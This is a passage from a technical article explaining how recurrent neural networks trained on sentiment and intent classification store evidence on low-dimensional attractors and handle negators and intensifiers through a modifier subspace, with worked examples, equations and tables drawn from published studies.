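The fixed points also differ in the time constant of their slowest mode, which varied along the line from hundreds to thousands of tokens. With a time constant of 300 tokens, 56% of a word's effect remains after 175 further words, compared with 94% for a time constant of 3,000. In the published reviews of Maheswaranathan and colleagues' paper, one reviewer suggested using this variation to find out what matters for performance, for example by testing whether evidence accumulates faster where the state drifts more.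 The same reviewer noticed that on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the more accurate of the LSTM and the vanilla RNN seemed to be worse at separating positive from negative words. If so, a cleaner line doesn't necessarily make a better classifier. The paper plots the time constants but doesn't relate them to performance.

The same reviewer asked the researchers to at least show what happens in the state space during "not bad". The final paper doesn't answer this, and a line along which the network only adds up evidence from each word can't explain it. The linearized network can't replace the full one either, because its errors build up over a review.

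The line may not consist of true fixed points, since almost any small change to the weights would destroy an exact line. According to *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024), a surface along which the state moves slowly survives such a change, and the size of the change sets an upper limit on the memory error. Trained networks seem to use such surfaces. In *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (2025), 97 of 100 networks learned a memory task. At least half of these had only one true fixed point at the end of training, and slow points made up the rest of the approximate line.

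*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) proposes replacing the line attractor as an explanation. It studies networks that make decisions from sensory inputs, where an earlier analysis had found a line of slow points. In its account, these points lie on a slow curve that leads to a single stable fixed point. When the relevant input is switched on, the curve changes smoothly and then contains an unstable point between two stable ones, so the state moves toward one decision or the other.

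These results come from tasks without text, but they apply to the sentiment networks in principle. On a slow curve, the total would drift toward the stable point and eventually disappear, though an ordinary review is too short for this to matter much.

### Several classes and the simplex

With more than two classes, a single total is not enough. Aitken and colleagues studied this case with natural and artificial texts and found that networks used the same kind of mechanism, accumulating evidence for each class on an attractor with only a few dimensions. The attractor's shape depended mainly on the dataset and was similar across architectures.

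Suppose a news article must belong to exactly one of $N$ topics. The network computes a logit $z_k$ for each topic, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between the logits, and $N$ logits have $N-1$ independent differences. A network that tracks the evidence for $N$ exclusive classes has to store $N-1$ quantities. With two classes this is one quantity, so a line is enough for binary sentiment.

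Aitken and colleagues found that the attractors for $N$ exclusive classes form a simplex with $N-1$ dimensions. A simplex is the simplest shape with a given number of corners, such as a line segment with two, a triangle with three or a tetrahedron with four. Each corner corresponds to strong evidence for one class, and states near the centre correspond to little or balanced evidence.

Take three topics and suppose that a word for each pushes the state in one of three directions, 120 degrees apart:

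$$v_1 = (1,\,0) \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The three pushes add up to 0. An article with three words for the first topic and one for each of the others moves the state to (2, 0), the same place as two words for the first topic alone. The network discards the part of the evidence that all three topics share, which can't affect the probabilities. Holding a position in this plane requires two eigenvalues near 1, compared with one in the binary networks.

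### Star ratings and independent labels

For reviews rated from one to five stars, Aitken and colleagues found that the network accumulates evidence in a plane, although five exclusive classes would need four dimensions by the argument above. The plane's two directions correspond roughly to sentiment (how positive the review is) and intensity (how extreme it is). The ratings have an order, and a two-star review shares much of its vocabulary with one-star and three-star reviews, so the evidence for the five ratings doesn't vary independently.

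A network could divide a single line from bad to good into five sections and assign one rating to each, but it needs a second direction to distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence for three stars. It should give every rating a similar probability when it has read nothing informative, but be fairly confident of three stars when it has read "okay", "average" and "nothing special". On a line, both texts leave the state in the middle and so receive the same probabilities.

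In tasks that allow several labels at once, the network computes a separate yes-or-no probability for each label. A comment can express both joy and surprise, or neither, and evidence for one need not count against the other. Adding the same number to every logit changes all of these probabilities, so none of the $N$ logits is redundant. Aitken and colleagues describe the resulting attractor as a hypercube. With two independent labels it is a square, whose four corners represent neither label, the first alone, the second alone and both.

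| Task | Quantities to store | Shape of the attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Two exclusive classes | 1 | Line |
| N exclusive classes | N − 1 | Simplex |
| Five star ratings | 2 | Plane |
| N independent labels | N | Hypercube |

The networks don't always follow this scheme. Aitken and colleagues report a UGRNN whose attractor was a square instead of the predicted simplex, and another exception with three labels from GoEmotions, a collection of comments tagged with emotions. The counting argument doesn't account for the square because a network needs $N-1$ quantities to represent every possible balance of evidence, but can sometimes pick the right class with fewer. Four classes can occupy the corners of a square, with each corner still the furthest point in its own direction.

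Using two dimensions instead of three can cause errors when a text contains mixed evidence. Suppose four classes lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and each word moves the state one step in the direction of its class. A text with five words for the first class, two for the second and four for the third ends at (1, 2). The evidence for the first and third classes mostly cancels, so the network chooses the second class, which had the least evidence of the three. With three dimensions, the network could have kept the counts separate. Such errors will be rare if most texts in a dataset clearly favour one class.

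### Predicting the shape from word counts

The shape of the attractor depends on how the evidence for different classes varies together in the training texts. Aitken and colleagues showed that simple word counts can predict the attractor's dimension and geometry. They used latent semantic analysis, which applies singular value decomposition to a table of word counts. The decomposition breaks the table into separate patterns, each with a singular value that measures how much of the table it accounts for. The number of large singular values is the number of patterns needed to describe the texts.

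The table illustrates this with an invented example about star ratings. It gives the average number of times each of five words occurs in a fixed amount of text at each rating.

| Stars | terrible | bad | okay | good | amazing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The average of every column is 2. After subtracting it, five rows could in general differ in four independent ways, but here only two singular values are above 0, about 7.1 and 5.3, so these rows differ in only two. The first is sentiment, which runs steadily from one star to five, with "terrible" at one end and "amazing" at the other. The second is intensity, which contrasts "terrible" and "amazing" with "okay". A network that adds up evidence from these words therefore needs only a plane to record all the differences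 between the ratings.

With three unrelated topics, by contrast, subtracting the averages leaves two equal nonzero singular values if each topic's own word occurs four times and the other two topics' words occur once each. The topics then lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The counts therefore predict the arrangement of the classes as well as the number of dimensions.

The success of such predictions supports the view that these networks mostly accumulate word evidence. But latent semantic analysis uses only word counts, which stay the same when a text is shuffled, so it can't predict any part of the state space that the networks use for "not" or "extremely".

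Training settings can change the attractor's shape even when the dataset stays the same. One example is $\ell_2$ regularization, a common setting that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Aitken and colleagues found that a stronger penalty reduced an attractor from two dimensions to one and finally to a single point. A likely reason is that the network needs large weights to retain a value. If all the weights and constants of a UGRNN were 0, its gates would equal 0.5 and its state would halve at every word. The penalty pushes the network toward this condition, so training preserves a direction of the attractor only if it reduces the classification error enough to offset the penalty on the weights it requires. An attractor with fewer dimensions than the word counts suggest may therefore result from strong regularization.

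### Voice-assistant requests and separate attractors

Networks trained on short requests fit this picture less well. In *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) trained vanilla RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs on SNIPS, a dataset of 14,484 requests to a voice assistant, such as "Play twenties on Groove Shark", spread almost evenly over seven intents. Seven mutually exclusive classes should require six dimensions. They trained ten networks for each combination of layer sizes and measured the dimension as the number of principal components needed to capture 95% of the variance in the states the networks visited.

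The dimension was often below six and depended on the sizes of the embedding and the hidden layer. In an example added in Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues' 2026 study, GRUs and vanilla RNNs with embeddings of 10 numbers and 20 hidden units needed four dimensions, while LSTMs of the same size needed five. For every embedding size tested, networks with at least one hidden-layer size solved the task in fewer than six dimensions without losing accuracy. The networks could evidently separate seven intents without storing all six differences. As with the square, this is possible if requests rarely contain mixed evidence, which seems likely when a request is only a few words long.

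In the 2026 study, the final states formed seven groups, one per intent. The researchers measured how well the groups were separated with the silhouette score, which compares a state's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means clear separation, and one near 0 means that groups touch. The final states scored between 0.72 and 0.83. The centre of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as its intent's readout vector, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.93. The groups lay at roughly equal distances from the starting state, like the corners of a simplex.

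Their fixed points, however, did not form a continuous surface. The search found a small number of separate points in each network:

| Network | Hidden units | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN | 10 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Vanilla RNN | 16 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

No network had seven stable points, so the seven intents can't each have their own. If the GRU with 16 units kept running without input, almost every state would eventually settle at one of its three stable points, and some intents would become indistinguishable. This doesn't harm classification, because the readout uses the state right after the last word, before it settles. Short texts may also explain why the networks learned no line or plane. A mode with an eigenvalue of 0.9 would shrink to almost nothing over a Yelp review,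 but it keeps 59% of its size over five words.

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues suggest that saddles steer the trajectories between regions. They report that in the GRU with 10 units, a saddle with one unstable direction separates each pair of stable points. This can only hold for neighbouring pairs, since five stable points form ten pairs and the network has six such saddles. These saddles also lie slightly closer to the origin than the stable points, at an average distance of 3.43 compared with 3.72. Their positions are compatible with a steering role but don't establish it, and the researchers leave the role of the fixed points and their basins of attraction to future work. Researchers could test the steering role by pushing the state across a saddle during a request and checking whether the predicted intent changes.

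### What uneven data does to the geometry

SNIPS is unusually balanced. In their 2026 study, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues also trained a 64-unit GRU on ATIS, a collection of real requests for flight information. About 74% of its sentences have the intent "flight". They analysed the 16 intents that occur in both the training and test data. The network classified 93.7% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 71% for always answering "flight".

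Nine components captured 95% of the variance, fewer than the 15 dimensions that sixteen exclusive classes would suggest. The frequent intents formed large, separate groups, while most of the rare ones fell together in one dense region. The low figure may be partly due to the measure itself. A direction that matters for only ten of the 888 sentences adds very little to the total variance, so it can be left out of the nine components even if the network uses it.

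The researchers then asked why the network fails on particular intents. They distinguished whether the network brings an intent's sentences to a region of their own, measured by the silhouette score, from whether the intent's readout vector points toward that region, measured by cosine similarity. The network must do both to classify the intent well. The F1 score summarises performance by combining the share of an intent's sentences that the network finds with the share of its predictions for that intent that are right.

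| Intent | Training sentences | Test sentences | Silhouette | Alignment | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Meal | 6 | 6 | −0.21 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Flight number | 12 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Aircraft | 81 | 9 | −0.13 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Quantity | 51 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

"Flight" meets both requirements, while "meal" meets neither. Sentences about flight numbers have their own region, but the readout vector points elsewhere, and the network classifies only two of the eight correctly. Sentences about aircraft are, on average, closer to another group than to each other, but the network classifies most of them correctly because the readout vector points at the centre of the aircraft group.

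The intent "quantity" is a problem for this explanation. Both measures are high, and the network finds all three test sentences, but it also assigns about five sentences of other intents to this class. The two measures describe where an intent's own sentences end up and where its readout points, but not how many other sentences that readout captures. The results also call for caution because some intents have very few test sentences. The perfect F1 score for "flight time", for example, is based on one sentence.

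## How negators and intensifiers change the effect of the next word

A line attractor adds each word's contribution to a running total, so it can't explain why "bad" counts against a restaurant in one review but slightly in its favour after "not". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that a modifier such as "not" pushes the hidden state off the line, to a place where the network responds differently to input. The next word then changes the logit by a different amount than it would have from the line. As the state returns to the line, the network goes back to adding each word's usual contribution.

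Each column of the input Jacobian $J_{inp}$ gives the effect of one word on the hidden state, and the columns depend on the state the network is in when it reads the word. By moving the state, a modifier changes the columns for all the words that could come next.

### A toy language with one negator and one intensifier

The researchers began with an artificial language in which they could define how "not" affects the words after it, because the label on a review doesn't specify this. Five of the language's words have valences of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, like "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome". An intensifier, like "extremely", doubles the valence of the next word. A negator, like "not", flips the sign of the next four words.

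Each training text consisted of 50 words in random order. The network had to output the running total after every word, so it received a target at each step instead of one label per text. A short example:

| Word | good | extremely | bad | not | the | awesome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Running total | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

"Extremely" and "not" change only what later words add to the total, not the total itself. If the network recorded "not" by moving its state along the line, the total would change immediately. So it needs to record the modifier in a different direction, one that has little effect on the readout.

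The GRU trained on this language had a line attractor for the total, and "good" and "bad" moved the state along it by one unit in opposite directions. "Extremely" and "not" pushed the state sideways to two different places, which changed the effect of the next word. After "extremely", "good" and "bad" changed the logit by about +2 and −2. After "not", they changed it by about −1 and +1.

In this network, the linear estimate of a word's effect averaged about 92% of the full effect, so the response to the word after a modifier is close to linear. Most of the nonlinearity that context requires lies in how $J_{inp}$ changes with the hidden state.

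To find which eigenmodes the modifiers use, the researchers also linearized the network around the fixed point nearest to the state after each modifier and compared the modifier's push on the state with the left eigenvectors. "Extremely" mainly activated a single mode that decays very fast, which suits an effect that lasts for one word. "Not" activated a pair of modes that rotate as they decay. Removing the fast mode from the state eliminated the effect of "extremely" on "bad". Removing the rotating pair eliminated the effect of "not" on "bad" in a phrase with neutral words between them.

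### Finding the modifiers in a network trained on reviews

Nobody had told the researchers which words act as modifiers in the GRU trained on Yelp reviews, so they needed a way to find them. They placed the network at a fixed point $h^*$ on the line attractor and let it read one candidate word. This gave the state $h^{mod} = F(h^*, x^{mod})$. They then compared the input Jacobian at the two states:

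$$\Delta J_{inp} = J_{inp}\big|_{(h^{mod},\,0)} - J_{inp}\big|_{(h^*,\,0)}$$

This matrix has one row per unit and one column per vocabulary word. The column for "good" is the change in the immediate effect of "good" when the candidate comes just before it. If the candidate is not a modifier, all the columns are close to zero. To summarise the matrix in one number, the researchers used its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries:

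$$\lVert \Delta J_{inp} \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (\Delta J_{inp})_{ij}^2}$$

The researchers computed it for the 10,000 most common words. Most values were small, but a few words had much larger ones. The researchers counted every word with a value above 0.1 as a modifier. They call this threshold arbitrary and report that their results don't depend much on it.

As expected, the words above the threshold include "not", "never", "definitely" and "overall". They also include "zero", "two", "poisoning" and "worst", which a list of modifiers from a grammar book would probably have left out. The number words make sense because reviewers of restaurants and shops often write "zero stars" or "five stars", and a reader can tell little about their opinion from "stars" without the number.

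Maheswaranathan and Sussillo don't explain why "worst" and "poisoning" pass the threshold. One possible reason is that the measure compares the new state with the starting point $h^*$, and $J_{inp}$ also varies somewhat along the line attractor. A word with a very strong valence moves the state a long way along the line, so it could pass the threshold without pushing the state far to the side.

The norm has two other limitations as a test for modifiers. It includes changes in directions that the readout ignores. It also weights every column equally, so a change in the effect of a word that rarely follows the candidate counts as much as a change in the effect of "good".

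When the researchers fed the network "extremely" or "not" and then blank input, the state left the line attractor and came back within about ten steps. Earlier plots had missed these excursions because they lie outside the first two principal components, where the line attractor had appeared. PCA is based on variation over whole reviews, and modifiers contribute little to that variation because they are a minority of words and their effects are brief.

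### Modifier barcodes

To find out what a modifier does to the prediction, one has to apply the readout. The immediate effect of a word $x$ on the logit, after a modifier, is

$$w^\top J_{inp}\big|_{(h^{mod},\,0)}\,x \;=\; w^\top J_{inp}\big|_{(h^*,\,0)}\,x \;+\; w^\top \Delta J_{inp}\,x$$

The first term on the right is the word's ordinary effect from the line attractor, which corresponds to its weight in a bag-of-words model. The second is what the modifier adds. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo call the list of these additions for many words $x$ the modifier's barcode. They computed it for only the 100 most positive and 100 most negative words, as ranked by a separate bag-of-words classifier, and report that the choice of words doesn't affect the results.

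The barcode of "the" is close to zero throughout, so words have about the same effect after "the" as without it. The barcode of "extremely" is positive for positive words and negative for negative ones, so both have a larger effect after it. The barcode of "not" has the opposite pattern, so "not" lowers the effect of words like "amazing" and raises the effect of words like "awful".

Whether "not" reverses a word's effect or only weakens it depends on how the word's barcode value compares with its ordinary effect. Suppose "awesome" ordinarily adds 2 to the logit. With a barcode value of −2.5, "awesome" after "not" lowers the logit by 0.5. A value of −1.5 is also negative, but "awesome" still raises the logit by 0.5, so "not" has only weakened the praise.

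The barcode is also limited to the change in the logit right after the word, because it uses the readout $w$. How much of this change lasts depends on the slowest mode, whose input projection changes by $\ell_1^\top \Delta J_{inp}\,x$. The immediate and lasting changes can differ because part of a word's effect may fade within a few words. A network could in principle also process context by changing $\ell_1$ itself, which the literature on decision tasks describes with selection vectors.

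All these measurements start from the same point $h^*$. The barcode of "not" could be different in the middle of a very enthusiastic review, where the state is far along the line, but the published analysis doesn't cover that case.

### Two directions for all the modifiers

To test whether each modifier pushes the state in its own direction, the researchers collected the states that all the identified modifiers led to and applied PCA to them. They made the resulting directions perpendicular to the line attractor so that movement along the line would not count as modification. Two components explained 96.2% of the variance, so the network handles most of its modifiers within a plane, which the researchers call the modifier subspace.

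Negators such as "not" and "never" lie on one side of this plane, and intensifiers such as "extremely" and "very" lie on the other. The two groups seem to act as opposite settings of the same mechanism. Intensifiers strengthen the effect of the valence words that follow, while negators weaken or reverse it.

The researchers also computed a barcode for each of the two directions. The barcodes are broadly similar, and the directions differ mainly in how quickly the state returns along them. But some words have different values in the two barcodes. "Stars" has a large value on the first, faster direction and almost none on the second. If the network uses the first direction to interpret "stars", words that specify the number of stars should push the state along it. "Zero" and "five" do, and they have no noticeable component along the second direction. A number usually comes immediately before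 "stars", so its effect does not need to last.

The subspace could still carry valence even though it was made perpendicular to the line. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, the network can store a push at right angles to the line if the push overlaps with the left eigenvector $\ell_1$. Some of the deflection caused by "not" could therefore end up in the running total. This would be useful for a word like "not", which occurs more often in complaints than in praise. However, when the researchers removed the subspace from the state at every step, the network lost the effects of modifiers but still added up valence as before.

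### A bilinear model of modification

If modifiers move the state within a few directions, a simple formula may describe how $J_{inp}$ changes along them. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo propose

$$J_{inp}\big|_{(h^{mod},\,0)} \approx J_{inp}\big|_{(h^*,\,0)} + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \left( (h^{mod} - h^*)^\top m^p \right) A^p$$

Each vector $m^p$ is a direction in state space. The expression in brackets is a number that measures how far the modifier has pushed the state in that direction. Each matrix $A^p$ has the same size as the input Jacobian and contains the change that a push of size 1 causes in the effect of every word. As the state returns to the line, the number in brackets shrinks and the modification fades.

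The formula is called bilinear because it is linear in the deflection and in the word input separately. Doubling the deflection doubles the modification, and for a given deflection, the word's effect is still a column of a matrix. The formula is nonlinear only because it multiplies the two.

Applying the readout turns the formula into a statement about word weights. Write $s_p$ for the size of the deflection along $m^p$, $\beta(x)$ for the ordinary weight of the word $x$, and $\beta^p_{mod}(x) = w^\top A^p x$ for its modifier weight. The effect of $x$ on the logit is then

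$$\beta(x) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} s_p\,\beta^p_{mod}(x)$$

This example uses a model with one term, $P = 1$, in which "not" gives $s = 1$ and "extremely" gives $s = -0.5$. With invented weights for four words, the effects on the logit are as follows.

| Word | Ordinary weight β | Modifier weight | After "extremely" | After "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awesome | +2 | −2.5 | +3.25 | −0.5 |
| good | +1 | −1.6 | +1.8 | −0.6 |
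| bad | −1 | +1.5 | −1.75 | +0.5 |
| awful | −2 | +2 | −3 | 0 |

One column of modifier weights is enough for both modifiers because they push the state in opposite directions. In this example, "not awesome" is slightly less negative than "not good", and "not awful" is neutral. A smaller push in the same direction as "not", such as $s = 0.3$, would only weaken all four words, as "somewhat" does.

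The researchers fitted $m^p$ and $A^p$ to the actual input Jacobians after all the modifier words. One term captured 83% of the variation, two terms 96% and three terms 98%. With a single term, the barcodes of all modifiers are scaled copies of one pattern. Judging by the 83%, this is already a fair description. With more terms, two modifiers can affect different words to different degrees, as "zero" and "never" presumably do.

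These percentages concern the matrix, not the classifier's accuracy, and they describe the fit to the same words used for fitting. The researchers tested the idea further by adding such modifier weights to bag-of-words models.

### Where the hidden state enters the input Jacobian

The mechanism requires $J_{inp}$ to depend on the hidden state. The form of this dependence varies by architecture, and comparing the update formulas shows why gated networks have an advantage.

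In the vanilla RNN, unit $i$ has the new value $\tanh(z_i)$, and with a blank input its summed input is $z_i = \sum_k W^h_{ik} h_k + b_i$. The input Jacobian then has the same form as at a fixed point:

$$(J_{inp})_{ij} = \left(1 - \tanh^2 z_i\right) W^x_{ij}$$

The old state appears only in the first factor, which scales each unit's response. This factor falls from 1 toward 0 as the unit nears its limits, but it is never negative. A modifier can therefore strengthen or weaken a unit's response to "good", but it can't reverse its direction.

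The network as a whole can still reverse the effect of a word by switching between units. Suppose two units each have an input weight of 0.5 for "good", but their readout weights are +1 and −1. When the state is on the line, the first unit is at $z = 0$ and the second is at $z = 3$, and the word "not" swaps these values.

| State | Factor for unit 1 | Factor for unit 2 | Effect of "good" on the logit |
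|---|---|---|---|
| On the line | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ +0.5 |
| After "not" | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.01 − 0.5 × 1 ≈ −0.5 |

If "bad" has the input weight −0.5 in both units, its effect changes from −0.5 to +0.5. So a vanilla RNN can in principle implement negation, but the solution is awkward because "not" has to push both units a long way, and other units have to cancel the change that this push makes in the logit. Small pushes have little effect where $z$ is near 0. For example, raising $z$ from 0 to 0.3 lowers the factor only from 1 to about 0.92.

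A gate provides a more direct way. *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) describes the UGRNN as a vanilla RNN with a single gate added, so it is the smallest step from one kind of network to the other. Besides a term like the vanilla RNN's, its input Jacobian contains the second term derived earlier, through which the next word acts on the gate:

$$(h_i - c_i)\,g_i(1 - g_i)\,W^{gx}_{ij}$$

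The difference $h_i - c_i$ between the unit's old value and its candidate can be positive or negative. Suppose "good" raises the unit's gate, so that the unit keeps more of its old value. Then "good" raises the unit if the old value is above the candidate and lowers it if the old value is below.

A modifier can therefore reverse a single unit's response by moving the unit's old value, $h_i$, from one side of the candidate, $c_i$, to the other. A small change is enough, because the term changes in proportion to $h_i - c_i$. The bilinear model contains the same kind of product, a deflection of the state multiplied by a weight for the next word.

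The GRU, the architecture that the researchers studied most closely, has one more route, through its second gate $r$. In the form given in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), the derivative of the candidate is

$$\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial x_j} = (1 - c_i^2)\left[\,W^{cx}_{ij} + \sum_k W^{ch}_{ik}\,h_k\,r_k(1 - r_k)\,W^{rx}_{kj}\right]$$

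Inside the brackets, the old value $h_k$ multiplies $W^{rx}_{kj}$, the new word's weight on the second gate. A modifier that changes the sign of $h_k$ therefore reverses that part of the word's effect on the candidate.

The trained networks are consistent with this analysis. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo repeated the main steps on an LSTM and found a similar set of modifiers, subspace and barcodes. They report similar results for the UGRNN. The vanilla RNN had no clear modifier subspace, and its logit for "awesome" was almost the same after "extremely", after "not" and with no modifier. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that this is because vanilla RNNs are hard to train, since the architecture could in theory implement the mechanism. The two-unit example supports the claim that it could, but doesn't show that training would find such a solution. Their experiments don't distinguish between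 a training problem and a limit of the architecture.

### Reversal or shift

In the simplest account of negation, "not" multiplies a word's valence by −1. Polanyi and Zaenen's *Contextual Valence Shifters*, an early rule-based treatment of such words, uses this account, giving "clever" a value of +2 and "not clever" a value of −2. For intensifiers, it adds or subtracts a point, so "suspicious" at −2 becomes "deeply suspicious" at −3.

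Taboada, Brooke and colleagues (2011), in *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis*, present a program that scores words from −5 to +5. Intensifiers multiply the score, with "very" adding 25% and "slightly" subtracting 50%. Negation moves the score 4 points toward the opposite sign. "Excellent" scores +5, so "not excellent" scores +1. Reversing the sign would give −5, the same score as "atrocious". "Sleazy" scores −3, so "not sleazy" scores +1, which they describe as damning with faint praise.

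Reversal also gives an odd result when a negator and an intensifier occur together. "Good" scores +3 and "very good" +3.75. Under reversal, "not very good" scores −3.75, which is worse than "not good" at −3, although most readers would take "not very good" to be milder. Under the shift, "not very good" is milder, at −0.25 compared with −1 for "not good".

In the bilinear model, "not" adds $s\,\beta_{mod}(x)$ to the word's ordinary weight $\beta(x)$. This addition varies by word and need not be proportional to $\beta(x)$, so the model describes negation as a word-specific shift. Reversal is the special case where the addition equals $-2\beta(x)$ for every word. A fixed shift in Taboada and colleagues' sense is another, where the addition is the same for all positive words and has the opposite sign for all negative ones.

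The mechanism therefore doesn't favour either account. The toy language defined negation as exact reversal, and the GRU learned it by pushing the state off the line. How a network trained on real reviews handles "not" depends on how reviewers use the word. Plotting the barcode values of "not" against the ordinary effects of the 200 probe words would show which account fits such a network. Reversal would produce a straight line with a slope of −2, and a fixed shift would produce two flat levels. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo don't report this comparison.

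They do say that their results agree with the linguistic finding that negation is better modelled as additive than as multiplicative, citing *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2014). That study used 2,261 negated phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, in which people had scored both the full phrase and the part being negated. It fitted several models to 1,845 phrases and tested them on the other 416. The table gives their average errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

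| Model of negation | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.280 |
| Reversal | 0.148 |
| One fixed shift | 0.145 |
| Separate shifts for positive and negative phrases | 0.142 |
| A separate shift for each negator | 0.142 |
| Separate shifts for each negator and polarity | 0.139 |
| The previous model, with memorised scores for phrases seen in training | 0.122 |
| A neural network that reads the negator and the phrase | 0.110 |

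A fixed shift is only 0.003 better than reversal, and Zhu and colleagues don't report a significance test for this difference. Taboada and colleagues found a similarly small gap. Their program classified 78.74% of 5,100 texts correctly with shifts and 78.37% with reversal, a difference of about 19 texts. Their better argument for the shift is how it handles individual phrases.

Taking the particular words into account brings the larger improvements. Four of the five most common negators shifted positive phrases by a significantly different amount than negative ones. Negators also differed from each other. "Is never" shifted phrases by 0.26 on average, and others shifted them much less. A few words that only weaken a statement, including "barely" and "unlikely", shifted phrases as much as some negators did. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the boundary between the two groups is fuzzy. This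 would be natural in a modifier subspace, where a weak negator and a word like "barely" could differ mainly in how far they move the state.

The neural network in the last row works on the grammatical tree of the phrase and is not recurrent in the sense used here. But its formula includes products of the negator's vector and the phrase's vector, so the meaning of each can change the effect of the other. The bilinear model also includes products of this kind.

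Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, reached a similar conclusion from a separate collection of scored phrases. Modifiers of the same type differed substantially in their effects, and a single modifier could affect different words in different ways. They recommend learning these effects from data, as a network trained on reviews does, instead of writing fixed rules. The evidence from annotated phrases supports the word-specific part of the bilinear model quite well, but gives little basis for choosing between a uniform shift and a uniform reversal as the better approximation.

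### Double negation, clauses and words that act backwards

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo left overlapping negations out of the toy language to keep its effects simple. A second "not" could not occur within four words of the first, and "extremely" could not directly follow itself. So the toy network never had to learn what two negators do together. In the Yelp network, they measured each modifier on its own, starting from the line attractor, and didn't test sentences such as "I can't say it was not good".

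If the pushes of two modifiers add up, the one-term model predicts their combined effect. In the example above, "not" has $s = 1$ and "extremely" has $s = -0.5$, so together they give $s = 0.5$, and "good" contributes 1 − 0.8 = +0.2. "Not extremely good" is then faint praise, less negative than "not good", which fits how people use such phrases. Two negators would give $s = 2$, and "good" would contribute 1 − 3.2 = −2.2. The second "not" would make the phrase more negative, when it should restore some of the praise. Two negators do reinforce each other in some dialects of English ("never had no problems"), but most reviewers don't use them this way.

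A network could handle double negation if modifiers also changed the effect of other modifiers. $\Delta J_{inp}$ has a column for every word in the vocabulary, including "not". After one "not", the push of a second "not" could point the other way and bring the state back toward the line. A barcode can't show this, because it records only changes in the logit. Testing for it would require measuring the component of the "not" column that lies within the modifier subspace. The published analysis doesn't include this measurement, so we don't know whether these networks cancel a double negation.

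The analysis doesn't cover clause structure either. A negator's scope, the part of the sentence it affects, often ends at a clause boundary. Wiegand, Balahur and Roth (2010), in *A Survey on the Role of Negation*, give the example of a reviewer who does "not like" a phone's design but adds that "it contains some intriguing new functions". "Intriguing" is outside the scope of "not", so it remains praise. Polanyi and Zaenen let every negator act on its whole clause, and call this a simplification.

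In the network, the effect of "not" fades as the state returns to the line. The words that follow "not" are also inputs, so they may change how quickly this happens. For example, "but" or a full stop could push the state back to the line early and so end the negation. If the rate of return were the same after every sequence of words, negation would fade as much across a clause boundary as across any other gap of the same length. The researchers observed the return with blank input after the modifier, so this observation can't show whether such words speed it up.

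"Although" is harder still. In "Although Boris is brilliant at math, he is a horrible teacher", an example from Polanyi and Zaenen, the praise should count for little because it is in the subordinate clause. A network could learn to weaken all valence words after "although", but it would have to stop at the comma. If the sentence instead began "Boris is brilliant at math" and continued with "but", the network would have added the praise to the total before it reached "but". It could correct the total only if the hidden state still held separate information about how much "brilliant" had contributed. The line attractor holds only the sum, so that information would have to be in some other direction. The barcodes would not detect it, because they measure a modifier's effect on later words.

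## How long a modifier acts, and why position in the document matters

A modifier changes the effect of later words only while the hidden state is off the line attractor, so how long it acts depends on how fast the state returns. In the GRU trained on Yelp reviews, the return took 5 to 10 steps of blank input. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also measured the return separately along the two directions of the modifier subspace. Averaged over all modifiers, the time constant τ was 2.6 tokens in the faster direction and 4.3 in the slower one, with some variation between words.

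If $k$ blank inputs come between the modifier and the word it should affect, a fraction $e^{-k/\tau}$ of the deflection remains:

| Words in between | Left with τ = 2.6 | Left with τ = 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 68% | 79% |
| 3 | 32% | 50% |
| 5 | 15% | 31% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | almost nothing | 1% |

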